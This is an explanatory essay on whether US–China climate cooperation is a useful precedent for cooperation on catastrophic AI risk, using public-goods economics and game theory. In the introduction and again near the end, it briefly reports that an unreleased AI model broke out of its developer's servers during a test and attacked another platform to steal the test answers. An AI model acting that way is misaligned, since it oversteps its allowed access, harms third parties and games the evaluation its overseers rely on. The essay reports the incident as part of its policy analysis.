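# How catastrophic AI risk differs from climate change as a subject of US–China cooperation

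## Why compare AI risk with climate change?

The United States and China emit more greenhouse gas than any other countries, and they also lead the world in artificial intelligence. For about ten years from 2014, with interruptions, their governments negotiated and issued joint statements on global warming while quarrelling about trade, technology and Taiwan. Many people who worry about advanced AI see this history as a precedent. They reason that if the two rivals could cooperate on one global danger, they can cooperate on another. The argument has become more pressing because the two governments set up an official AI dialogue in September 2026, as ChinaTechNews (2026) reported in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Earlier that month, the headline of *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026) also gave the obvious difficulty, that each country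 sees the other as the problem.

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass harm across borders through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Misuse could mean a terrorist group using a model to guide it through making a pathogen. An accident could occur, without anyone intending harm, if an AI system running a power grid misread a fault and cut off electricity to several countries in midwinter. Loss of control means that a system pursues something its developers did not want and they cannot readily stop it. *Frontier Panic* (Wakefield, 2026) recounts a small real case from July 2026, in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of the company's secure servers during an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the test answers. Some commentators replied that the testers had deliberately switched off the guardrails. Even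 so, people who fear catastrophe worry that a more capable system could behave the same way in pursuit of a larger goal.

### Public goods, free-riders and two games

Whether the climate precedent carries over to AI depends a good deal on what kind of good the two countries would be cooperating to protect. Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if people can be kept from using it. A sandwich is both. A film in a half-empty cinema is excludable, because viewers need a ticket, but hardly rival, because one more viewer takes nothing from the rest. Fish in the open sea are rival but not excludable, because every fish one crew lands is gone for the others, but anyone with a boat can go after them. Economists call a good that is neither rival nor excludable, such as street lighting, a public good. A stable climate is a public good for the whole planet.

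Public goods encourage free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. Ohio bears most of the cost of closing a coal plant there, but everyone, including people in Shanghai, benefits from the slightly cooler climate. So every government has a reason to wait for others to act first.

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, has two simple models of this kind of problem. They look alike but require different remedies.

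Two shopkeepers on one street would both like Sundays off. If both close, each values the result at 3. If both open, they split the same customers, lose their day of rest and get 1 each. If only one opens, that one takes all the trade and gets 4, and the other gets 0. If a shopkeeper thinks the neighbour will close with probability *p*, closing is worth 3*p* on average and opening is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. Opening is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so both open, and both do worse than if they had closed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint.

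In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and the stag is worth 4 to each. Either can leave and catch a hare alone, which is worth 2. A hunter who waits for the stag without a partner gets nothing. If the partner waits with probability *p*, waiting is worth 4*p* on average, so a hunter should wait when *p* is greater than one half. Neither hunter gains by leaving a partner who waits, but one may still leave because they doubt the other will stay.

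The difference between the two games matters a great deal to diplomats. In a stag hunt, good evidence that the other side is holding back is enough to make holding back sensible. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone also has to change the payoffs, through penalties, rewards, or a long relationship in which a country that cheats now loses cooperation later. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, in effect treats AI as a stag hunt, in which restraint makes sense for each country only if it is confident enough that something constrains the other too. Wagman therefore proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which are supposed to provide that confidence without trust. If AI is really a prisoner's dilemma, a country that felt sure of its rival's restraint would have an ideal opportunity to race ahead, so the plan would have to depend much more on the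 brakes than on the warning signs.

### What the two governments promised on climate

Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made the first big joint climate announcement in Beijing in November 2014. Obama pledged to cut net US greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025. Xi pledged that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, earlier if possible, and that about 20 percent of its energy would come from non-fossil sources by then. China had never before agreed to a peak. The Obama administration estimated in a White House fact sheet, *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation*, that the American target would roughly double the yearly pace of cuts, and that China would need 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of new zero-emission capacity, more than the capacity of all its coal plants at the time. The two countries also extended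 a shared clean energy research centre for five years, agreed to contribute equal funding to a carbon storage project in China, and promised to work together on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of potent greenhouse gases.

Each government chose its own climate target. Both were willing to act partly because each stood to gain something for itself, beyond the benefit shared by every country. China was already fighting air pollution in its cities, and burning less coal helped with that whether or not any other country followed. The United States wanted to lead on climate. In *Four lessons from 30 years of US-China climate cooperation*, Wang and Bland describe quiet diplomacy by John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua, later their countries' climate envoys, who knew that each side had to be able to present the joint statement as a win.

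The Paris Agreement followed in December 2015. Its parties aim to hold global warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, and each sets its own target, called a nationally determined contribution. Wang and Bland credit the American and Chinese statements of 2014 and 2015 with much of the momentum behind the agreement, and with pushing China to accept transparency measures under it. The first Trump administration's withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, and President Joe Biden brought the United States back on 19 February 2021, according to 21st Century Chronicle.

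The two governments tried again at the UN climate conference in Glasgow that November. In the *U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* (2021), China said it would phase down coal consumption during its 2026–2030 five-year plan and draw up a national plan on methane. The United States restated its goal of electricity free of carbon pollution by 2035. Both intended to announce their 2035 climate targets in 2025 and create a working group that would meet regularly. The climate think tank E3G found no new commitment on coal in the declaration (*The US-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s*). Li Shuo of Greenpeace China told Scientific American that the Americans were unconvinced by China's targets and the Chinese doubted that the Americans would keep their promises (*U.S.-China Deal Boosts Climate Talks in Final Stretch*).

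Beijing broke off the climate talks in 2022 over a US politician's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed the next year. They led to the *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis*, which Kerry and Xie released in November 2023. Both countries backed a global effort to triple renewable energy capacity by 2030. They said they expected a real fall in emissions from electricity generation within the decade, and they aimed for at least five large carbon capture projects each by 2030. They also agreed that their 2035 targets would cover the whole economy and every greenhouse gas, which was new for China. That is probably the firmest sentence in the document, where most of the other verbs are "intend", "support" and "aim". The envoys also decided to "operationalize" the working group promised in Glasgow two years earlier. Wang and Bland trace some of the Sunnylands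 wording into the decision that nearly 200 countries reached at the UN climate conference a few weeks later.

As of December 2026, the United States has left the Paris Agreement and is leaving the treaty beneath it, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. President Donald Trump gave notice on Paris in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, the date given in the United Nations notice *United States of America* (2025). That same month, Trump signed a memorandum directing the country to leave 66 international bodies and treaties. *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026), by the environmental research institute WRI, notes that these include the convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments. Leaving the convention takes a year, so the United States remains a party until 27 February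 2027, according to a second United Nations notice, also titled *United States of America* (2026). Washington sent no official delegation to the UN climate conference in Turkey in November 2026, the second in a row it has missed. American governors and members of Congress attended after Democratic victories in the congressional elections and promised that the country would rejoin the Paris Agreement, as Volcovici (2026) reported in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*.

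US–China cooperation on climate is a weaker precedent than it sounds. The two rivals announced parallel promises that helped bring about the Paris Agreement, but each promised things it had its own reasons to want, and the American commitment has twice failed to outlast a change of president. China stayed in the agreement both times. It seems to have been acting in its own interest rather than playing a stag hunt, in which a hunter whose partner leaves should give up on the stag and catch a hare.

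### Who draws the comparison, and for what

Officials mostly compare AI with climate change when they want to create an institution. In February 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The news site Creati.ai covered the launch under the headline *UN Launches "IPCC for AI" to Bridge Global Divide and Scientific Consensus* (2026). The label describes the hope fairly well, which is that governments that start from the same facts should find it easier to agree on what to do. But the launch was awkwardly timed, because Trump had ordered the United States out of the original IPCC only a month earlier. The panel published its first report on 1 July, in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. Its co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, told UN News (2026) that no country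 can deal with the technology alone.

Others want a treaty. In *World Needs U.N. Convention on AI*, Tamminen (2026) cites the experience of climate change in calling for one. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog, use other precedents. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, they cite nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as dangers that the world has already learned to govern (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026).

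Climate campaigners who write about AI tend to want to help the younger movement on AI risk avoid their mistakes. The anonymous essay *Notes from the other existential risk*, from the summer of 2026, lists five, including one about China. For years many in the climate movement saw China as an obstacle to cooperation, with some reason, since it refused binding targets and contributed to the failure of the 2009 Copenhagen summit. China now makes over 80 percent of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. The essay concludes that writing off a rival early can be a serious mistake for AI too. It does not recommend trust without verification, and it points out that China is still the largest emitter by far.

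*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts from when ChatGPT was still new, recommended building organisations, being patient and accepting small victories. *What AI governance can learn from climate* treats three decades of climate governance as a valuable experiment in managing a slow danger to civilisation, while granting that this governance has not worked especially well.

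Some people also make the comparison to frighten readers or to mock those who are worried. Bregman's *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* calls a graph of AI progress scarier than the carbon dioxide graph that Al Gore made famous, because the line climbs faster. Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* notes that the climate writer Bill McKibben signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and concludes that climate alarmists are now selling fear of AI.

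Very little of this bears on whether the US and China would keep an agreement on AI. A lesson about how to run a campaign can be sound even if the diplomatic precedent does not apply, and vice versa.

### One feature at a time

People have also compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, the human brain and the arrival of aliens. No such analogy fits in every respect, so each point of comparison has to be checked separately.

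The two dangers are fairly similar in form. A warmer climate makes floods and heatwaves more frequent and more severe, and the spread of AI raises the odds of many separate accidents and attacks. In both cases feedback makes forecasting hard. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, goes further and finds a point of no return at the centre of both debates: tipping points for climate and self-improvement for AI. The climate half of that comparison needs qualifying. *Notes from the other existential risk* recalls that campaigners treated 1.5°C as a point of no return, although scientists had described many thresholds at different temperatures, some of which play out over thousands of years. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, the movement had to explain that it had not lost. Second Thoughts expects most harms from AI to grow gradually too. The big exception is that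 there may be a threshold at which AI escapes human control, and nobody knows where it is.

Another similarity is that giant companies are central to both problems. But for decades few people in the fossil fuel industry admitted that there was a climate problem, as Second Thoughts observes, whereas many AI developers openly say that their technology could be dangerous.

The UN can copy the IPCC's structure to create an "IPCC for AI", but the new body would lack the kind of evidence that made the IPCC useful. The IPCC reviews a large published literature, mostly by researchers at universities and public agencies who study the planet as a single system and agree that humans are warming it. AI researchers agree much less about the dangers of AI. Many of the best informed work for the companies that build the models, and they study particular systems more than the effects of AI on the world.

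Preventing AI misuse is a public good, as cutting emissions is. If one country keeps a model that could help to design a pathogen out of criminal hands, people everywhere are safer, and that country pays for it. But unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide, the model is valuable to whoever has it. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, and the size of AI's benefits makes restraint much harder to argue for. The paper also argues that cooperation on AI is easier in one respect, because the climate has billions of emitters, while only a handful of companies and perhaps a dozen or two states matter for AI, at least for now.

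Lessons from climate cooperation therefore apply to AI only if the two problems are similar in specific ways, most importantly in what each government would gain by breaking a deal and whether the other would notice in time. The fact that both dangers are global and frightening does not answer either question.

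## Is AI a global commons?

People who call AI a global commons may mean either of two things. In law, a global commons is an area or resource beyond any state's jurisdiction, such as the high seas, outer space or Antarctica. No state may claim sovereignty over any part of the high seas, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from appropriating the Moon. Antarctica is a less clear case because seven countries claim parts of it, but the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze those claims. In economics, a commons is a shared resource that people can use up and that is hard to stop anyone from using. A village pasture can be a commons in this sense even though it is inside one country and subject to its laws.

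Economists treat the atmosphere as a commons, but its legal status as one is doubtful because each state is sovereign over the airspace above its territory. Yet carbon dioxide emitted in Shanxi spreads around the whole planet. In 1988, Malta asked the UN General Assembly to declare the climate part of the "common heritage of mankind", a phrase that lawyers already used for the minerals of the deep seabed and that suggested shared ownership. The Assembly chose "common concern of mankind" instead, and governments later wrote "common concern of humankind" into the preambles of the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement. This weaker phrase gives nobody a share in the climate, but it makes each country's emissions a legitimate subject for all the others.

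AI is not a global commons in the legal sense. A data centre in Virginia is under American jurisdiction, just as one in Hangzhou is under China's. The term "common concern" would suit catastrophic AI risk much better, since it covers things that happen inside a country's borders and do damage outside them.

### Sorting the goods

The economic question has several answers, because "AI" can refer to several different goods.

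| Good | Rival? | Excludable? |
|---|---|---|
| The atmosphere as a place to put emissions | Yes | No |
| AI capability: chips and data centres | Yes | Yes |
| AI capability: a model on its developer's servers | No | Yes |
| AI capability: an open-weight model | No | No |
| Knowledge of how to make AI safe | No | Only while it is secret |
| The absence of an AI catastrophe | No | No |

The atmosphere has limited room for emissions. The IPCC estimated in 2021 that people could emit about 1,150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020 and still have a two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 2°C. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes a year. Each tonne emitted in Ohio leaves less room for emissions from Shanghai, and nobody can stop a country from using the atmosphere. This makes the atmosphere a commons, like the fish in the open sea, and explains why so much of climate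 diplomacy is about who has already used the room and who should get the rest. A stable climate is a separate good, a public one, which people lose when they emit too much.

Chips and data centres are private goods, because a chip training one model cannot train another at the same time, and governments can restrict who gets chips. In November 2026 Washington tightened its limits on remote access to advanced chips. Experts said the change closed a loophole that had allowed access to billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's best hardware (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*). Climate negotiators have never had a comparable threat or offer to make, because the United States cannot ration China's use of the atmosphere.

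A trained model is harder to classify. It is essentially a very large file of numbers. Copying it costs almost nothing and takes nothing from anyone who already has it, although running it still requires chips. If a company keeps the file on its own servers and sells access, the model is a club good, like a film in a half-empty cinema. If the developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, it can no longer exclude anyone. Strictly speaking, that makes the model a public good, and it also means nobody can take the model back if it turns out to be dangerous.

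Whether AI models are excludable depends on what developers and governments decide, and they can change their minds. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on China's AI policy, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China describes speculation that Chinese companies will soon have to stop publishing their models. Rising training costs make it more tempting to charge for access, and more powerful models are riskier to release. Schaefer took a July 2026 speech by Xi as a sign that China is not ready to give up on open models yet.

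Knowledge of how to make AI safe is not rival. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to tell when a model is lying, a second laboratory can use the method without taking anything from the first. The discoverer can keep the method secret, but usually not for long. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers in this field tend to post their papers publicly. But the people, money and computing power that produce the knowledge are rival and excludable. Some safety methods also make models more capable, which gives a government a reason not to share them.

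The absence of an AI catastrophe closely resembles a stable climate, because one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's and no country can exclude others from it. In both cases, a country can also protect itself to some extent. The Netherlands can raise its dikes against a rising sea, and a rich country can stockpile vaccines or take its power grid's controls offline. Those who can afford this protection have somewhat less reason to help with prevention. But such protection would probably do little against a very capable AI system that had escaped human control.

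The climate precedent therefore applies to what both countries want to avoid, but much less to what each would have to give up. A climate deal limits their use of the atmosphere, which neither owns, while an AI deal would require each to show restraint with technology that it owns and its rival badly wants.

### Whose job is a public good?

Several prominent groups began calling AI safety a global public good in 2024. Blomquist, Siegel and fourteen co-authors asked whether it helps to describe it this way, and found that the groups were referring to different goods. The co-authors came from the University of Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, two Chinese universities and several other organisations.

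Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice that September for the International Dialogues on AI Safety meant technical safeguards and ways to verify them. The 21 signatories of the Manhattan Declaration, released the same month, meant scientific understanding of what AI can do. A Chinese report launched in Shanghai in July focused on the ability to govern AI, including rules and practices that countries can learn from each other. The UN's advisory body on AI took the broadest view, including scientific knowledge, standards and the infrastructure that poorer countries need to develop AI. At a workshop on the paper in December, participants suggested three more candidates: human agency, a shared stock of safety expertise, and AI systems that serve the public.

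Some of these are public goods and some are not. Continued human control over the decisions that matter is a public good, because no country can keep the benefit to itself. Computing infrastructure for poorer countries is a worthy cause, but it consists of private goods that somebody has to pay for and give away. Blomquist and colleagues separate the core good from the tools that help provide it. Safe AI can be a public good even if the tests, experts and computers behind it are excludable or rival. This distinction seems right and is probably the paper's most useful idea, because it explains how two governments can sincerely want the same outcome and still refuse to share the means of achieving it.

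The paper does not choose among the framings or recommend particular policies. Its general advice is to identify the safety work that can credibly be separated from capability work, and to share it in ways that protect each country's secrets, perhaps through intermediaries that both sides trust. It also recommends matching the remedy to the problem. It would be a waste of time to negotiate a treaty for a precaution that a single company can take by itself, or to press individual companies to take one that works only if every country does. According to the paper, much of the work will probably start at home, as it did with nuclear power, where the Three Mile Island accident led to better American safety rules before it influenced international ones.

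Their main worry is that AI companies could deflect blame. Most people now hold the leading AI companies and their host governments responsible for making AI safe, which places a clear moral duty on a few identifiable actors. If AI safety becomes a good that all of humanity should provide, a company in San Francisco can say that it is doing its share and that the real problem is the lack of global coordination. Companies may also spend less on safety research if they expect to pay for it alone and then have to hand over the results.

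Climate negotiators addressed a version of this problem in the 1992 convention with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country had a duty to act but the duties differed. Poorer countries had feared that emissions limits would keep them from industrialising, and Blomquist and colleagues expect similar fears about AI safety rules. The case for differentiated duties is, if anything, stronger for AI, because every country emits greenhouse gases but most have no frontier AI developer and can contribute very little to the safety of the most capable models.

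The paper also raises the more hopeful possibility that a great power might supply a good deal of AI safety out of self-interest, for example by setting strict standards for its own companies. The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a public good to provide it without help. Suppose that a safety programme costs $10 billion and prevents expected damage of $30 billion in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere. The United States would come out $20 billion ahead even if no other country contributed. The paper adds that powers acting separately may still push one another into a race and lose much of the benefit.

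### Adding up, weakest link, best shot

Public goods also differ in how contributions combine to produce the total. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish three patterns, which economists have discussed since the 1980s. The differences between these patterns matter more for US–China cooperation than the label "public good" does.

With some goods, contributions add up. If three countries cut their emissions by 5, 3 and 1 million tonnes, the atmosphere receives 9 million tonnes less, and the effect on the climate is the same whichever country makes the cuts. Some of the reduction leaks away, because a country that burns less oil makes oil slightly cheaper for everyone else, who then burn more. But a tonne avoided in Ohio still lowers global emissions by most of a tonne, even if China does nothing.

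Other goods depend on the weakest link. Three families live on a low island, and each builds the sea wall along its own stretch of coast. The walls are 5, 3 and 1 metres high. The island is protected only against floods of up to 1 metre, because the water comes in at the lowest point. Raising the highest wall from 5 metres to 6 makes nobody safer, but raising the lowest from 1 metre to 2 doubles the protection for everyone.

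For some goods, only the best single contribution matters. Suppose three laboratories each design a test for hidden dangerous behaviour in AI models, and the tests catch 50, 30 and 10 percent of cases. If everyone can use the best test, and the weaker ones catch nothing that it misses, the world can detect 50 percent of cases, and improving the third laboratory's test from 10 to 20 percent would not raise that figure.

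AI safety includes goods of all these types. Blomquist and colleagues give common safety standards as an example of adding up, since broad participation leaves developers fewer places to go to escape the rules. They think a breakthrough in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended) could be a best shot. They compare basic monitoring of AI development to disease surveillance, where an outbreak in the one country without it can spread to all the others.

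Preventing a catastrophe is closest to the weakest-link case, though the sea wall example slightly exaggerates how little everyone else's efforts matter. Suppose there are ten frontier developers and any of them could cause a catastrophe by itself. If their risks are independent, the chance of getting through a year safely is (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₁₀), where each *p* is one developer's risk for the year. If nine careful developers each run a risk of 1 percent and one reckless developer runs a risk of 20 percent, the total risk is about 27 percent. Making the nine careful developers ten times safer lowers it only to about 21 percent, while making the reckless one as careful as the others already were lowers it to below 10 percent. These percentages are invented, but in any group where one developer is far more dangerous than the rest, safety efforts by the careful developers reduce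 the total risk much less than the same efforts would at the reckless one.

A best-shot success in safety research does not remove the weakest-link problem, because even a brilliant safety method protects people only if the most careless developer adopts it.

A recent decision by the AI company Anthropic suggests that one developer can achieve little by slowing down alone. At the end of November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay in pretraining its next model (pretraining is the long first stage of training). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the delay into its model of AI progress and found that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of two to three days later, an estimate the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). A coal plant that closes for six weeks avoids six weeks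 of its emissions, but Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, partly because the company's other research continues.

That makes it an imperfect example of the weakest link, since rivals' actions only partly explain the small effect. Other kinds of restraint had larger effects in the same model. Amodei had also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that applying this rule to every improvement from January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. These forecasts have wide margins of error, but the gap between a few days and two months suggests that what developers refrain from doing matters a great deal, as well as how many of them refrain.

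Lifland and Amodei seem to disagree about whether China has to take part in reducing the risks of AI. By Lifland's reading, Amodei believes that the right choices in the United States could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Their disagreement depends on how long it takes to learn to build advanced AI safely. The United States might manage this within its lead if it takes a year, but if it takes ten, the precautions of careful American companies would not protect against less careful developers elsewhere.

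China's emission cuts kept their value when the United States left the Paris Agreement. AI safety measures in one country, however, could lose most of their value if developers in the other were reckless enough. Each government therefore has a stronger interest in the other's conduct than it does on climate change, but also a readier excuse for doing nothing itself.

### Beijing offers, Washington refuses

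Chinese officials talk about public goods more than American ones do, but they mainly mean access to AI. In September 2025 Xi called for AI to be an international public good that benefits humanity (Cao, Tan and Deng, 2025, *Global cooperation in AI highlighted*). At the World AI Conference in Shanghai the following July, he said China was committed to "providing international public goods relating to AI" and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years (Xi, 2026, *Full text*). Thirty countries would also get to use a Chinese AI weather warning system.

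In economic terms, training places are private goods that China is giving away, and a warning system is a club good until China opens it to everyone. The offer may do a lot of good, but giving more countries access to AI is a different project from preventing a catastrophe, and could conflict with it if the access extended to dangerous capabilities.

Xi also addressed catastrophic risk in the same speech, calling for early warning and emergency response systems and for measures to prevent loss of control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the DigiChina forum, believes this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She is not sure he meant the term as AI safety researchers do, since "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control or to a preference for domestic technology. Xi also asked countries to oppose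 "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Fortune (2026) reported that remark alongside the American-led restrictions that keep advanced technology from China. Calling AI a public good helps Beijing in its dispute over chips, because it makes withholding the technology from a country look wrong.

China has also built an institution around these ideas. It proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement commits the organisation to promoting AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). WAICO had 38 members by mid-August, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc,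 2026).

Critics suspect that China founded WAICO mainly to gain influence. Schaefer calls it a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and a way to push poorer countries towards Chinese AI products, though she finds its offer more attractive than those of most similar bodies China has tried to found before. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an effort to shape the rules outside the UN system. Guterres does not seem to have objected. He attended the signing, and the next day he called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi put forward in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

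The American government rejects global rules on AI outright. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate the technology, as Castillo and Kurtenbach reported. But he also told the other leaders that the risks needed careful management, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Opposition to global rules still allows a deal between two countries, and Washington had agreed to a dialogue with Beijing only two months before.

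The British foreign policy institute Chatham House argues that the United States has no reason to bind itself by treaty, because it hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home whenever it likes, and that at present it prefers to shield them from regulation altogether. This is a fair account of American incentives if the danger comes only from American companies, but it is much less convincing if safety depends on the least careful developer anywhere, because American law cannot bind a reckless developer in China. China talks of public goods, but according to Chatham House it cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods.

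The US is meanwhile organising its own group, called Pax Silica, whose members cooperate on secure supply chains and economic advantage. According to Stanciuc, American officials have been drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they cannot belong to both groups. If they send it, AI governance itself will start to look like a club good, provided separately by each group to its members.

Americans who want AI development to slow down also face suspicion. Siegel (2026), in *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation*, collects examples of prominent Americans who describe campaigns for a slowdown as manufactured or as helpful to Beijing. David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, found it telling that China has no comparable groups pushing for a pause. Trump said that only China was happy about the opposition to AI and data centres. Siegel does not try to determine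 whether any of the campaigns has Chinese backing. But the accusation makes sense only if restraint is a sacrifice that benefits China, and people who fear a catastrophe think restraint would protect Americans too.

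## How do the incentives to hold back differ?

A government that cares only about its own people will still cut some emissions. Suppose, with invented figures, that each tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage worldwide and that 15 percent of it falls on one country. Avoiding a tonne saves that country $30, so it gains from any cut that costs less than $30 a tonne. If avoiding a tonne costs $50, the country loses $20, even though the world as a whole gains $150.

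Two countries in this position can both gain by agreeing to cut emissions. If each spends $50 on cuts, each avoids $60 of damage, half of it because of the other's cuts, and comes out $10 ahead. But a country that does nothing while the other cuts gains $30, and a country that cuts alone loses $20. Each does better by doing nothing, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma arises because most of the damage from each tonne emitted falls on other countries.

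A country can sometimes escape this dilemma without diplomacy. If cheaper solar panels lower the cost of the cut to $25, or a hotter climate raises the damage to $400 a tonne, the cut pays for itself whatever the rival does.

Holding back on AI has a different drawback from holding back on emissions. A country that slows AI development may fall behind a rival that doesn't, and most of what it fears losing would go to that rival.

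### A dilemma that may not go away

The essay *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that this makes AI the harder problem. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. The essay ranks four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), first for player A, then for player B, then for humanity.

| | Climate, short term | Climate, long term | AGI |
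|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 4 |
| Only A holds back | 1, 4, 2 | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 4, 2 |
| Only B holds back | 4, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 4, 1, 2 |
| Neither holds back | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 |

In the short term, climate is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival cuts emissions, a country gets a payoff of 3 by cutting too and 4 by polluting. If its rival pollutes, it gets 1 by cutting and 2 by polluting. In the long term, the damage becomes so large that a stable climate is the best outcome for each country, and the game becomes a stag hunt. The essay gives overfishing the same two sets of payoffs. With AGI, the payoff for defecting while the other player cooperates stays at 4 however long the game lasts, so the best outcome for humanity is never quite the best one for either player.

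The essay gives three reasons for the difference. Overfishing depletes fish stocks, which reduces the reward for further fishing, but using AI does not deplete it, and an early lead may even grow. Countries negotiate over climate for decades and can punish one another for cheating, whereas a race to AGI might be over after one round. Anyone can see a fishery collapse, while a rival's AI progress and safety failures are mostly hidden.

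The point about depletion seems right about AI but too optimistic about climate. Burning coal remains almost as profitable for an individual country as the planet warms. Rising damage does eventually make a $50 cut worthwhile, as in the example above, but a country would then benefit from making the cut even if others did nothing, so this is not a stag hunt. For climate change to be a stag hunt, there would have to be something like a tipping point that countries can avoid only by acting together.

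Countries may have repeated chances to punish cheating on AI too, but those chances shrink as AGI gets closer. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research institute RAND (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that choose in each round between careful and accelerated development. The game ends when AGI arrives, and in each round before then both countries get returns from ordinary AI progress. They can agree to be careful and threaten to race forever if the other cheats. The threat works if AGI is far enough away and ordinary returns are better when both countries are careful than when both race. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the countries can expect nine rounds of ordinary returns first, but if the chance is 50 percent, they can expect only one. Climate negotiators who fail one year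 can usually try again the next.

Some AI failures become public. The OpenAI model that escaped its servers in July 2026 attacked another company, which made the incident hard to hide. A failure that stayed inside a laboratory could remain secret much longer.

The essay also points out that a country gets the 4 for racing alone only if it keeps control of what it builds, and racing makes that less likely. If racers would probably lose control, winning is worth closer to 1, and the game starts to look like a stag hunt after all. But the players have to believe this. According to the essay, fishers learn the danger of overfishing as the fish run out, whereas for AGI somebody has to supply the evidence and persuade both sides.

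### How dangerous must racing be?

Working out how much danger it would take to change which game the countries are playing requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking doesn't show. As an invented example, suppose that shared restraint is worth 6 to each country, winning alone is worth 10, losing is worth 0, and an even race is worth 5 to each if it ends safely. A catastrophe is worth −20 to both.

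Now suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent if one country races and 10 percent if both do. A country that races alone gets 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20, or 8.5 on average, which is more than the 6 it gets if both hold back. If its rival races, it gets −1 on average by holding back and 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20, or 2.5, by racing too. Each country therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2.5 each instead of the 6 each they would get if both held back.

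If the chances are 20 and 30 percent instead, the same sums give a different game.

| Average value to a country | Risk 5% with one racer, 10% with two | Risk 20% with one racer, 30% with two |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone | 8.5 | 4 |
| Both race | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| It alone holds back | −1 | −4 |

The payoffs in the right-hand column form a stag hunt. A country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too (6 rather than 4), and one that expects its rival to race does better by racing (−2.5 rather than −4). The game becomes a stag hunt when *q*, the risk with one racer, passes the point where racing alone is worth as much as shared restraint. Solving 10(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 6 puts that point at *q* = 4/30, or about 13 percent.

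The rivalry and the prize are the same in both columns, and only the danger differs. Nobody can measure the danger in advance, so which game the governments play depends on how large they believe it is. They will both hold back only if both believe it is high. If Beijing puts the risks at 20 and 30 percent but knows that Washington puts them at 5 and 10, it will expect Washington to race and will race as well.

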